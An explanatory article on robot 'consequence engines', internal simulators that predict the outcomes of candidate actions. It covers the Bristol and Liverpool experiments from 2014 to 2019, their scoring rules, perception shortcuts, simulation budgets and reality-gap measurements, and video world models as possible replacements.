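# Consequence engines: robots that simulate the outcomes of their actions before acting

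## What a consequence engine is and where the idea came from

A consequence engine is a part of a robot that simulates each action the robot could take next and predicts the outcome for the robot and people nearby before the robot moves. It uses an internal model, which is a simulation inside the robot's control system of the robot itself, its surroundings and the other agents in them. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, developed the idea with Christian Blum, a doctoral student from the Humboldt University of Berlin, and Wenguo Liu, a researcher in Winfield's laboratory. They first reported it running on real robots in 2014.

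Part of their aim was ordinary safety. A mobile robot that shares a corridor with people usually moves slowly, flashes a light and stops when a sensor detects an obstacle. Blum, Winfield and Verena Hafner observe in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) that this relies mostly on people to notice the robot and step aside, and that it is inadequate when a robot must cross a crowd quickly, such as in an emergency. The other part was ethical. Winfield's group quotes *Moral Machines* (2009), in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen held that an autonomous system meant to minimise harm must consider the harm its actions might do when choosing between them. A robot that only stops for obstacles has no information about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

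### Once round the loop

The loop starts when a component called the object tracker-localiser in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) supplies the position and heading of the robot and of everything else that moves. The engine sets up its simulated world to match, then works through a list of candidate actions, the robot's possible next moves. For each one, it runs the simulation forward for some seconds, records the result and resets the simulated world to the present moment. A copy of the real robot's controller steers the simulated robot, so that it should react to a wall or a passer-by much as the real one would. An evaluator turns each recorded result into a score. Once every candidate has a score, the results go to the robot's ordinary controller, which carries out one of the actions, and the loop begins again with fresh data. On the 2014 robots, a full loop took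 half a second.

*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) gives an example of how the consequence engine and the robot's controller select an action. A robot is approaching a wall on its left and a hole straight ahead. It can go ahead left, go straight, go ahead right or stand still. In simulation, the robot hits the wall after 5 cm if it goes ahead left and falls into the hole after 10 cm if it goes straight. Going ahead right gives 20 cm of clear travel, and standing still gives none. The engine rules out the first two actions and passes the other two to the controller as equally safe. The controller then chooses ahead right because that brings the robot closer to its destination, which the engine does not take into account.

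In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield compares the consequence engine to a governor. It runs beside the main control loop and blocks actions with bad consequences. Without it, the robot would still drive around, but with no foresight. Depending on the robot's purpose, "bad" might mean unsafe, unethical, or contrary to an industrial safety standard. The simulation is the same in all these cases, and designers change only the test they apply to its results.

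### The robot, the human and the hole

An engine that only labels actions safe or unsafe has nothing to pass on when no action is safe. Winfield and colleagues therefore use a scale of danger, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, and score each action twice, once for the robot and once for any human in the scene. Their worked example again has a robot near a hole with four possible moves, but now a human is also walking towards the hole, on the robot's right. A fall into the hole scores 10, and a low-speed collision scores 4 because they consider it unsafe but probably low-risk.

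| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot avoids the hole; human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot stays safe; human falls in |

If the robot looked after itself alone, it would go left or stand still. Both score 0 in its own column, and both leave the human to fall. Winfield and colleagues add a rule that can override the robot's own safety. Put in plain words, it runs:

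> IF the human's score is the same whatever the robot does,
> THEN output the actions that are safe for the robot;
> ELSE output the action or actions with the lowest score for the human.

The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the first branch does not apply, and the engine allows only the action with the lowest score, "ahead right", which drives the robot into the human's path. This gives the robot a score of 4 when it could have had a 0, but bumping into her is the only action that keeps her out of the hole. Calling the engine a governor understates its role in a case like this, since blocking three of the four actions has the same effect as ordering the fourth.

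The researchers chose the numbers as illustrations, and the exact score for the collision hardly matters, because any score for the human below 10 gives the same answer. Suppose the collision scored 6 for each party. A robot that minimised total danger would compare 12 for the collision with 10 for standing still, and let the human fall. The 2014 rule would still send the robot to the right, even if the collision destroyed it, because the robot's own score doesn't count when the human's scores differ between actions. The simulation predicts the collision, but the designer has to decide beforehand that a bump is better than a fall.

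The opening condition, "the same whatever the robot does", also covers a human who will fall in every case, as well as one who is safe in every case. If the robot were too far away to reach her, all four scores would be 10, the first branch would apply, and the robot would simply keep itself safe. That seems right, since nothing it could do would help. But the robot would do the same if the only move that could save her were missing from its list of candidate actions.

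Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely matches the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The robot avoids collisions unless a collision is the lesser harm. The researchers add that this does not make the robot ethical in any sense that an ethicist would have to accept.

### Where the idea came from

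Winfield's group traces the idea back to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking works by modelling. An engineer turns a planned bridge into numbers, reasons from those numbers to others, and turns the result back into a fact about the bridge, without sending a train across to see whether it holds. Craik found the same three steps in machines. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor is a set of pulleys on levers and looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations in the way the tide does. Another of his examples was the anti-aircraft "predictor", which worked out where to aim at a moving aeroplane. Craik wrote that an animal carrying a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. A consequence engine follows his steps closely. Its tracker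 turns the scene into coordinates, its simulator computes later coordinates, and its controller turns the result into motion. Craik also warned that any working model is an analogy and eventually breaks down, because it has some property that the real process lacks or lacks one that the real process has.

The term grew out of a remark by John Holland, the American computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, which are search methods that imitate natural selection. Holland wrote in 1992 that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the consequences of its actions "without actually committing itself to those actions", and Winfield and colleagues took from this the idea of the model as an engine for estimating consequences. Holland's own models were rather different from theirs. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) explain in *Adaptive Computation* that he thought of a model as a simplification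 that treats many states of the world as one, under a heading such as "moving object", and that predicts well as long as the grouping preserves what matters for the next step. An adaptive system learns its groupings from experience and keeps refining them. The 2014 robots did not learn their models this way. Their programmers wrote the simulated world in advance, and Winfield and colleagues concede that their robot therefore could not respond to changes in its environment.

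In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) sorts creatures by how they try out behaviour, in a scheme he calls the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Darwinian creatures are born with their behaviour, and natural selection tests it. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions in the world and repeat the ones that succeed, which works well as long as an early mistake does not kill them. Popperian creatures reject the worst options beforehand in some sort of inner environment, so that, in a phrase Dennett borrows from Karl Popper, their hypotheses die in their stead. Winfield places his robot in this scheme by calling it an artificial Popperian creature.

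The label fits, although Dennett attached two conditions to it. The inner environment must, more often than not, favor actions that the real world would also reward. And theorists must not picture it as a replica of the outer world, because they would then have to explain how all that information got in. Winfield's robots do carry something close to a replica. People programmed the arena into the simulator, and an external motion-capture system, a set of cameras that follows markers on the robots, reported where everything was. This is legitimate in a laboratory, but it means that the robots' success in the arena is weak evidence about how they would do in places that nobody has measured beforehand.

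The nearest thing to a biological counterpart is a theory by the Swedish physiologist Germund Hesslow. In *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002), he argues that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. On his account, the brain can prepare an action without carrying it out and produce sensory activity without any outside stimulus, and a prepared action can by itself evoke the sensations that would normally follow it. One simulated step can then prompt another, so an animal can assess a whole course of action before taking a physical risk. Hesslow applies this to an old experiment in which rats found food in both arms of a T-shaped maze, one ending in a dark box and the other in a light one. The rats later received shocks in a dark chamber elsewhere. Back in the maze, they went straight to the light side, although no one had ever punished them for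 going to the dark one. Hesslow's explanation is that when a rat began to turn towards the dark box, it called up the sight of the box, and the resulting fear stopped the turn. In his theory, the judgement of outcomes also comes from past experience, as learned emotion, whereas in a consequence engine it comes from a table of scores and a rule that somebody wrote.

Engineers had put simulators inside robots before 2014, and Winfield and colleagues single out two projects from 2006. In the first, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged, starfish-shaped robot that learned a model of its own body. After damage, it learned its altered body and recovered its ability to move. Its model did not include its surroundings. In the second, Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga had a robot simulate both itself and its environment while it planned a route with incomplete knowledge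 of its own abilities. Winfield and colleagues credit them with perhaps the first experimental proof that a robot can use a model of itself to foresee and avoid unsafe actions. The hole experiment built on this by also simulating another agent, whose outcome could outweigh the robot's.

Control engineers would recognise the phrase "internal model" but would mean something else by it. Their model describes the machine they want to control, which they call the plant, and typically takes the form of a set of linear differential equations such as

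*x′ = Ax + Bu + d*

where *x* is the state of the machine (its position and speed, say), *x′* is the rate at which that state changes, *u* is the command, *A* and *B* are fixed matrices that describe how the machine responds, and *d* is a disturbance from outside. With such a model an engineer can design a controller that copes with reasonably well-defined uncertainty. The surroundings appear only in *d*. A gust of wind and a pedestrian would enter the equation in the same way, as a push of a certain size, and the equation could not represent the fact that the pedestrian is about to fall into a hole. A consequence engine gives the pedestrian a position, a heading and a future. The price is heavy computation at every decision, and a great deal more that the model can get wrong. The contrast applies to the classical methods that Winfield and colleagues cite; planners for self-driving cars routinely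 predict the motion of other road users.

### The experiments from 2014 to 2019

In 2014 Winfield, Blum and Liu staged the hole scenario with small wheeled robots, some of them acting as proxy humans. Their robot headed off a lone proxy every time, but when there were two it saved at least one in only about 58 per cent of 33 runs. Robots also played the humans in the later experiments described here. In 2015 Winfield worked with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool to apply formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check what a program can and cannot do, to the way a robot chooses its actions. The corridor study by Blum, Winfield and Hafner followed in 2018, with one robot using an engine to cross a narrow arena among five others that stood in for inattentive pedestrians. Around the same time Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield moved the idea to small humanoid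 robots. In 2019 the Bristol and Liverpool researchers combined this work in an ethical layer, a separate control layer that checks what the robot's ordinary controller proposes and can override it. They designed the layer's reasoning so that they could verify and log it.

Consequence engines are relevant to the debate over autonomous weapons. How the law of war applies to an attack depends on details such as who is present and what harm the attack would do. Critics doubt that rules written in advance, like those in the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots, can anticipate all these details. Winfield's claim that a robot with an internal model could in principle respond safely to hazards it had never met seems to address this doubt. However, he made the claim about robots that work beside people, and only for hazards that the robot can perceive and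 whose effects it can simulate.

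## Reading the scene and choosing which actions to simulate

The engine needs a description of the current scene before it can simulate anything. The description must include everyone's position, heading and speed, where the walls are, and what can hurt whom. If part of it is wrong, the engine compares its candidate actions in a simulation that does not match the real scene. In the Bristol experiments, nearly all of this information came from equipment outside the robot or from the experimenters.

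### Where the laboratory robots got their information

The 2014 robots wore yellow "hats" with pins for small reflective spheres. A Vicon motion-capture system tracked the spheres, and Winfield and colleagues passed its measurements to the ethical robot as a "virtual sensor". The hole, a 60 by 60 cm square in an arena of 220 by 180 cm, existed only in the software, and the ethical robot got its location through the virtual sensor. The proxy human had no such sensor, so it drove towards the hole like a person who had not noticed it. The ethical robot relied on its own sensors only at close range, where infrared detectors kept it from bumping into things.

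The corridor experiment worked the same way. Its motion-capture system measured positions 50 times a second and broadcast them 15 times a second, slightly more often than the robots updated their own motion, so that no robot steered using outdated positions. Each robot also had a camera, which the experimenters did not use.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two NAO humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 m. The robots wore clip-on helmets with reflective beads, and four overhead cameras tracked their positions and headings 30 times a second. Two small tables, each with its own pattern of beads, marked the places where a robot could go, A and B. The danger was only a label, which the experimenters gave to one of the tables and changed from one experiment to the next. The only information the ethical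 robot sensed for itself was speech. It could recognise the orders "Go to location A" and "Go to location B" when the proxy human spoke them.

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues in the Bristol and Liverpool group, dropped even that. It kept the overhead cameras and the two labelled objects, and a script decided whether the robot's destination counted as a human order.

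### What this took out of the test

These arrangements were a reasonable way to begin, because they let the researchers study the engine without first solving machine perception. But they removed several hard problems. The robots did not have to recognise a person, because the experimenters had decided which set of markers stood for the human, or spot a hazard, because it was already labelled in the data. They also did not have to cope with occlusion, where one object hides another. Cameras above the arena report positions wherever the robot is facing, whereas a robot in a hospital corridor cannot see someone who is about to step out from behind a trolley.

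A mistake in reading the scene can cause harm even when the simulator and the rule work as designed. If the hole is missing from the robot's map in the four-action example, going left, going straight and standing still each score 0 for the human, and only the collision scores 4. The 2014 rule outputs the three actions that score 0, and the robot's controller, which favours progress towards its destination, may well drive it straight into the hole. The human falls in as well. If a detector instead mistakes a shadow for a hole, the rule makes the robot bump into a person who was safe.

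Repeating the loop with fresh data does not help with this kind of error. A small mistake about someone's speed matters less as the robot gets closer, but a hole left out of the robot's model of the scene will be left out each time the loop repeats.

Small errors in measuring the scene also matter. When the corridor team compared simulated and real paths, they found that the coordinates from their professional motion-capture system were misaligned by about 3 degrees, because somebody had laid the calibration plate on the floor by hand. Over a metre of travel, that puts a robot about 5 cm to one side. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* attributes most of the growth in prediction error to this misalignment and considers it far larger than the simulator's inaccuracies.

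The same team found that whole runs gave remarkably similar results in simulation and with real robots. One of their two explanations was that the tracking system had almost no measurement noise, and they warned that estimating other robots' positions from a camera is difficult in a real application. The close match is therefore good evidence about their simulator but very little evidence about a robot that relies on its own cameras. They suggested that a robot could in principle track the others with a camera and computer vision, or that everyone in the scene could broadcast their own position. Broadcasting might work among delivery robots in a warehouse, but a hole can't broadcast its position.

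Other research on ethical machines made the same simplification. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed working systems and found that the case studies either used very simple methods for gathering evidence or had some "oracle" supply the facts in a convenient form. One example is Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots. Arkin's group called it a major assumption that a machine could tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of battle, and their test scenarios provided the target information in advance. A consequence engine has no advantage over written rules here, since both need correct information about who is present.

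### A grid of destinations

Once the engine has a starting scene, it needs a list of actions to simulate. In the 2014 robots, the humanoid NAOs, and the 2019 system, each candidate action was a place to go, and the robot's ordinary controller worked out how to get there.

Winfield and colleagues chose candidate destinations by laying a grid over the floor. There was time to simulate about 30 candidates between decisions, too few to cover the whole arena at a useful spacing, so they placed a grid of 6 by 5 points on a 1 by 1 m area around the hole and the robot's goal. Some of the points lay inside the hole. Each point became the action "drive there, avoiding obstacles on the way". The corridor robot used a longer grid of 6 by 3 points and, to save computing time, ignored destinations outside an area of attention around itself. Even with a coarse grid, a robot does not have to move in jerks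 from point to point, because it can change its destination several times on the way and so pass between the points.

The points on a grid are chosen without regard to ethics, so nobody has to guess in advance which move will save the human, as long as one of the points does. But the designers put the grid around the hole because they knew where the hole was, and a robot in an unfamiliar building would not have that help. The method also scales badly. At thirty points per square metre, a room of 10 by 10 m needs 3,000 points, a hundred times as many as the 2014 system could simulate. Adding a choice of three speeds would triple the number of simulations.

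Bremner and colleagues make a similar criticism. They think the grid was practical only because the experimental setting was so constrained, and expect that in most settings engineers would struggle to divide the space suitably and to provide enough computing power. They also object that the ordinary controller had to propose every possible destination, including ones unrelated to its task, so the engineers had to rebuild it to suit the ethics.

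### Two goals and three points on the path

Vanderelst and Winfield cut the list to at most five candidates. Their robot first uses the direction of the human's gaze to predict which table the human is walking to, and draws a straight path there. The candidates are the two tables and three evenly spaced points along that path, where the robot could get in the human's way. The controller discards any point the robot cannot reach before the human does. If the human is moving at less than 5 mm per second, the controller treats the human as standing still and lists only the two tables.

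The reachability test depends heavily on speed. The ethical robot walked at up to about 8 cm per second and the proxy human at about 3 cm per second. The researchers chose this difference to give the ethical robot more room to intercept. The human took 30 seconds to reach a point 90 cm ahead, and in that time the ethical robot could cover 2.4 m, most of the length of the arena. A real adult walks at more than 1 m per second and would reach the same point in less than a second, while the robot moved no more than about 7 cm. Unless the robot was already standing in the right place, the controller would discard all three points and leave it with only its two tables.

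Vanderelst and Winfield kept the list this short partly so that the robot could respond quickly. They also cite Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, whose model of how people reason and switch strategies fit best when it assumed that people weigh no more than two or three alternatives at a time. From this they infer that an ethical robot should need only a few. The inference is weak, because people who consider few options can overlook better ones, and Vanderelst and Winfield note that a person can stop and think for longer. People may also be good at thinking of the right two or three options, whereas the robot's short list depends on the method used to fill it.

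The researchers chose these options using their own knowledge of the experiment. Dennis and Fisher point out that the underlying controller must have been using ethical considerations implicitly to generate them. The task of walking to A or B gives no reason to consider three points on someone else's path.

### A planner that runs only when it has to

Bremner and colleagues moved this knowledge out of the controller and into the ethical layer. Their layer sits between the part of the robot that chooses tasks and the part that turns a task into movements, and it works in steps:

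1. The controller proposes its ordinary tasks, in this case walking to A and walking to B.
2. The layer simulates each one and measures how close the human would end up to the dangerous object.
3. If the human would end up too close in every case, the layer starts a planner. "Too close" meant within 1.5 m in most of the experiments.
4. The planner finds the earliest point on the human's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, and adds two evenly spaced points further along.
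5. The layer simulates the three new tasks and chooses from all five.

Vanderelst and Winfield's NAO robots considered intercepting the human whenever the human walked, even towards the safe table. The 2019 robot considers it only when its own plans would leave the human in danger. Most of the time, it therefore simulates two actions instead of five, and the controller needs no ethical content.

In the rescue run they describe, the proxy human set off towards the dangerous object A while the robot's own goal was B. The simulations showed that the human would come too close to danger whether the robot walked to A or to B. The planner then offered its three points. The robot would have reached the furthest one too late, but going to either of the other two would stop the human in time. The robot went to the nearest one, cut the human off, and then went on to B. Without the planner, the robot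 could only have chosen between walking to A and walking to B, and the human would have ended up in danger however it scored them.

The trigger keeps the planner switched off if even one proposed task leaves the human just outside the limit, although an interception might have kept the human much further away.

### Why a veto is not enough

The simplest ethical layer only rejects actions the controller proposes. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), a summary of a talk, Winfield starts with an engine of this kind and extends it so the robot can find the actions that would do the least harm to a human.

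A veto works well wherever doing nothing is harmless, because a robot with no permitted action can stop. Arkin's governor, for example, blocks a command to use lethal force if the command violates a prohibition, and a weapon that isn't fired does not itself hurt anyone. In the hole scenario, however, standing still scores 10 for the human. A layer that could only veto might block all of the robot's plans, and she would still fall. A veto can keep a robot from injuring someone, as the first half of Asimov's first law requires, but preventing harm "through inaction", as the second half requires, takes an action that a person or program must first include among the robot's options.

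Dennis and Fisher call a system reactive if it only vetoes or ranks the plans it receives, and proactive if it can suggest a different course. Most systems in their survey were reactive. The consequence engines were partial exceptions, since they did turn a robot away from its own task to help another, but only because their controllers had listed the helpful moves beforehand. Winfield (2018) writes in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the engine may rule out unsafe actions or recommend new ones to prevent an accident. But in that account the robot's controller generates all the possible actions, so the engine can recommend only those.

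The difference also affects what engineers can check. A separate ethical layer is attractive partly because they can verify it without verifying the whole robot. If the controller supplies the rescue moves, verifying the layer can prove only that it picks the best of the actions it is given. If the planner is inside the layer, engineers can at least examine together how it proposes actions and how it chooses among them.

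Proposing actions brings risks that vetoing them does not, because a mistaken proposal can send the robot into somebody's path, while a mistaken veto usually leaves it standing still. Proposing also raises the question of when a robot should interfere. Dennis and Fisher describe a home-help robot whose owner smokes. People are entitled to smoke in their own homes, so the robot might check that the owner understands the dangers and then leave them alone. To do this, it has to propose asking a question, and neither a grid of destinations nor a set of interception points includes that action.

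### The limits of a written recipe

Bremner and colleagues' planner follows a heuristic, a rule of thumb they wrote for this one experiment. They say that it "does not generalize well" because each new situation needs its own heuristic, and that it is easy to imagine situations where one would be hard to write. They add that even in their simple demonstration its plans were probably not the best available.

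A person standing still is one such situation. When the proxy human stood still in their experiments, the robot inferred no destination for it and took it to be safe. This was correct because the only hazard in the arena was an object that never moved. But suppose a forklift is reversing towards someone who has stopped to read a message. The robot has no path along which to propose points, and its simulated world, which contains only static objects, can't represent the moving forklift. The useful actions would be to shout or to block the forklift. The difficulty of working out which facts and actions are relevant is part of what philosophers call the frame problem, and the programmers of these robots dealt with it by choosing the facts and actions by hand in advance.

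Bremner and colleagues suggest replacing the recipe with machine learning, specifically Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes. This method simulates a few actions, uses the results to estimate how good the untried ones are likely to be, and then chooses what to simulate next. It could find actions that nobody had written down, but it needs a single score to optimise, which their ethical layer deliberately does not produce. The layer compares actions on one measure at a time, in order of priority, because people can follow that reasoning and software can check it. Engineers would therefore have to give the wider-searching planner its own score and make sure that it favoured the same actions as the layer's reasoning.

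## Running the simulation and measuring its errors

Once the engine has a description of the scene and a list of actions, it can predict each action's outcome. The published experiments used two hand-written simulators, one fairly detailed and the other very simple.

### Two hand-written simulators

The small wheeled robots used Stage, an open-source robot simulator. It needed more computing power than the robots carried, so Winfield and colleagues ran it on a laptop that exchanged data with the robot over WiFi. For the corridor study, Blum's team turned Stage into a server. The engine sends it the robots' positions, headings and controller settings and the number of seconds to simulate, and the server returns the complete path of every robot. To run more simulations, a designer can add servers and divide the requests among them.

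The copied controllers run inside Stage at the same ten steps per second as on the real robots. Their short code makes a robot drive straight at a given speed, drive to a given point, or turn away from whatever the infrared sensors detect. Stage supplies the sensor readings, and the team adjusted the simulated sensors and motors until the simulated robots turned near walls and near each other much as the real ones did. The engine can therefore predict chains of events that nobody programmed, such as one robot turning away from a wall into the path of a second, and both then turning again.

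Copying the code works this well partly because the controllers keep no memory from one step to the next. Once Stage has the positions, headings and speeds, it has everything the real robots would act on. A person's next move also depends on where they want to go, which tracking systems don't measure.

The humanoid NAO robots used a much cruder simulation. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes it for a game in which the proxy human had to walk to one of two buttons on the floor, and only the ethical robot had been told which was correct. The program first predicted that the proxy human was heading for whichever button lay closest to its direction of movement. It then extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths brought the robots within 0.5 m of each other, the program predicted that their avoidance routines would stop them both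 there. Otherwise it predicted that each would reach its destination. The ethical robot could also point at a button, and the program predicted that the proxy human would always obey. The prediction for each action consisted of the final *x* and *y* coordinates of the two robots. The whole loop ran about once a second.

Vanderelst and Winfield call this kind of extrapolation a low-fidelity simulation and contrast it with high-fidelity programs, such as Stage, that model physics and sensors. The simple version was probably good enough in the NAO arena, because two slow robots walked across an open floor to one of two known places. But the extrapolation keeps only the end positions, so a path that crossed a dangerous spot and finished somewhere safe would count as safe. Stage returns the whole path, so the engine can check every moment of it.

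### The simulation budget

The robot keeps moving while the engine works, which limits how much it can simulate. The number of candidate actions it can compare is

*n = S × T / L*

where *S* is the speed of the simulator relative to real time, *T* is the time between decisions, and *L* is the look-ahead time, or how many seconds into the future each simulation runs. Stage ran at about 600 times real time and the robots made a decision every 0.5 s. This gave a simulation budget of 600 × 0.5 = 300 s of simulated time per decision. With a look-ahead time of 10 s, the engine could compare 30 actions. Winfield's group chose 10 s because the ethical robot could travel 1 m in that time, and the proxy human 0.7 m, which left enough room for one to get out of the other's way or to head it off.

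Looking 20 s ahead would cut the list to 15 actions, and so would deciding twice as often. A faster robot does not necessarily need a faster simulator. If it moved at 1 m/s but still checked its options every 5 cm and looked 1 m ahead, it would decide every 0.05 s with a look-ahead of 1 s, and could still compare 30 actions. In practice, though, a faster robot needs more room to stop, so it has to look more than 1 m ahead, which shortens the list.

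The formula also assumes that the robot sticks to one action for the whole simulation, although it can choose a new one every half second. Checking every pair of successive choices from a list of 30 would take 900 simulations, and checking every sequence of three would take 27,000. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* describes this as a search tree that grows too fast to explore, and lists it among the problems the study left unsolved. Blum's team simulated each action to the end without a change of plan, so their engine cannot find a plan such as "wait two seconds, then go left". It can only find that standing still is safe now, and check again half a second later.

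To reduce the number of simulations, the team had the engine ignore destinations and other robots outside the area of attention. They modelled the area's shape on the attention of prey animals, with a shorter reach behind than in front, and chose its size by testing in simulation. On average it left about half of the 18 grid points to consider, and the engine ran about nine simulations per decision. Even if all of them had run for 15 s, the longest time the team allowed, they would have used about 137 s of the 300 s available. The short reach behind was safe in this experiment because the other robots drove at 60 to 80 per cent of the ethical robot's top speed and could not catch up with it while it kept moving, but a person running down a hospital corridor could.

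### Why looking further ahead can paralyse a robot

If the look-ahead is too short, the robot predicts a collision when it is too late to turn. A long look-ahead uses up the available computing time and lets prediction errors grow. It would cause a problem even with a perfect simulator on an unlimited computer, because in a corridor full of moving robots, another robot will sooner or later come too close whatever the robot does. If each second of a simulated path carries a 5 per cent chance of a close encounter, about 60 per cent of paths are clear for 10 s, but only about 5 per cent are clear for a minute. With a long enough look-ahead, every action leads to danger, and the robot has no reason to prefer one to another, a state Blum's team call "effectively paralyzed".

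One remedy is to give distant dangers less weight than near ones. The corridor team did not need it because their budget already limited the look-ahead to about 10 s. They adjusted the look-ahead separately for each action, between 7.5 and 15 s. If an action turned out safe, the engine simulated it for 50 per cent longer at the next decision. If it turned out dangerous, the engine cut the time by 20 per cent and reran the simulation at once.

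If an action was safe at 10 s, the engine simulates it for the full 15 s at the next decision. If that run shows danger, the engine tries again at 12 s, then 9.6 s, 7.7 s and finally the minimum of 7.5 s, until a run shows no danger. All five runs take about 52 s of simulated time, a sixth of the budget, for one action. If the danger lies 9 s ahead, the run at 7.7 s no longer includes it and the engine accepts the action as safe. This is sensible in a corridor, where the robot has 9 s to turn aside and will check the same danger many times before then. It would be a poor rule for an action that the robot could not reverse, because the robot would have no later chance to change its decision.

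### The corridor experiment

The corridor experiment was the first to compare robots with and without a consequence engine over many runs. In an arena of 2.2 by 1 m, one robot had to travel 2 m from one end to the other while five others, the proxy humans, drove straight ahead at fixed speeds and turned away from obstacles. Blum's team placed these five at random positions with random headings before each pair of runs. For the engine, the team defined danger as any other robot being within 22 cm at any moment of the simulated path.

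For comparison, the same robot crossed from the same starting arrangement without the engine. It drove straight at the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors, which have a range of a few centimetres, detected something. The team drew lots to assign the physical robots to their parts, so that a particularly good robot could not bias the result. They ran the comparison 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

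| Average per run | Real, no engine | Real, with engine | Simulated, no engine | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to reach the goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Simulations per decision | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

The engine cut the share of time in danger by a factor of about twelve in the real runs, but the robot's path was 37 per cent longer and its crossing took 61 per cent more time. In simulation, the increases were 27 per cent in distance and 41 per cent in time. Time rose more than distance because the robot sometimes stopped to let others pass.

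Longer crossings also lower the percentage, since the same half second of danger is a smaller share of a longer run. Multiplying the average percentage by the average crossing time gives roughly 5 s of danger per real crossing without the engine and 0.65 s with it, which is still a large reduction of nearly eight times. Robohub's summary of *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* reports a fall from about 20 per cent to zero, which is closer to the results of the simulated runs than to those of the real ones.

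The comparison somewhat favoured the engine. The results defined danger using the same 22 cm distance that the engine was designed to keep, whereas the other controller reacted only at a few centimetres and had no instruction to keep further away. That controller did avoid collisions, so the experiment measured how much distance the robots kept and provides little evidence about injuries. The robot without an engine also had no access to the other robots' tracking data. A robot that used those data to steer away from anyone who came near, without simulating anything, would have been a stronger comparison. The experiment shows that a robot that looks ahead keeps its distance better than one that doesn't, but it doesn't establish how much of the benefit requires a full simulator. The paper cites Johansson and Balkenius, who found that a purely reactive robot can do better than one that anticipates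 when the task is simple, and that the benefit of anticipation depends on how good the predictions are.

### Measuring the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between simulated and real behaviour. Blum's team measured it first on individual paths. They recorded the paths of six robots driving around the arena for 489 s. From each moment in the recording, they used Stage to predict the paths for various look-ahead times. They compared the predicted and real paths, dividing the cumulative error by the length of the real path.

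For longer look-ahead times, this error rose linearly, as expected from the 3-degree misalignment of the tracking system. With a fixed error in direction, the gap between the predicted and real positions grows in proportion to the distance travelled. The sum of these gaps grows with the square of the distance travelled, so dividing the sum by that distance gives a straight line. Errors in Stage itself should have grown faster. At full speed, the misalignment puts a prediction about 8 cm off after 15 s, more than a third of the 22 cm safety distance, though this error shrinks as two robots approach each other.

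The second measurement is the difference between the real and simulated columns of the table. Without the engine, both robots covered 1.93 m, but the simulated one took 25.3 s, 29 per cent longer than the real one's 19.6 s. This timing error matters little in a corridor, but in the hole experiment what happened to the human depended on whether the robot arrived a second earlier or later.

With the engine running, simulated robots were still in danger 0.35 per cent of the time, and real robots 2.05 per cent, about six times as much. In the simulated runs, the robot's internal model matched its world exactly, because Stage simulated both. The difference suggests that about five sixths of the real robots' remaining danger came from the mismatch between the model and the world, rather than from the short list of actions or the limited look-ahead. The figure for simulation may be slightly too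 low, because the team left out the 10 to 20 per cent of simulated runs in which a robot got stuck on a wall or on another robot.

This sixfold difference arose even though the tracking was nearly perfect and the engine had the exact code that controlled the other robots. A robot among strangers in a hospital or an armed robot on a battlefield would have neither advantage.

### Replacing the simulator with a learned one

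Stage can simulate an arena only after a person has described it. For robots that work outside the laboratory, the corridor team wanted to replace the hand-written simulator with learned models of the environment and of the people and robots in it. But in 2018 they judged that learned models could not yet match Stage in detail and precision. Researchers have since built world models, which are simulators trained from data, and many recent ones generate video.

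A world model takes the current camera image and a sequence of movements, and generates the video that the robot's cameras would record if the robot made them. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes the usual way of running one. A policy, the program that turns images and an instruction into movements, receives a real starting image and produces a short sequence of movements. The world model generates the resulting video. The policy then receives an image from that video and produces its next movements, and so on to the end of the task, without a real robot moving. So far, researchers have used this mostly to test policies before putting them on robots, because real trials are slow and expensive. A consequence engine would need the same ability, but to choose the robot's next move.

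*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind, reports one of the largest checks of a simulator against real robots. The team further trained Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on recordings of robots at work, so that it could follow a sequence of robot poses and show the scene from four cameras at once. They then tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, both in generated video and in more than 1,600 real trials. People watched the videos and judged whether each attempt succeeded.

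The simulator ranked the eight versions by performance correctly or nearly so. The team also tested changes that were absent from the policies' training, such as a new tablecloth, a soft toy left on the table, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. They edited the starting image to include the change, then built the same scene by hand to check the prediction. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that stray toys would matter least and an unfamiliar object most. The videos also showed why the policy failed with unfamiliar objects, as when the robot was told to pick up a pink brush and reached for a banana.

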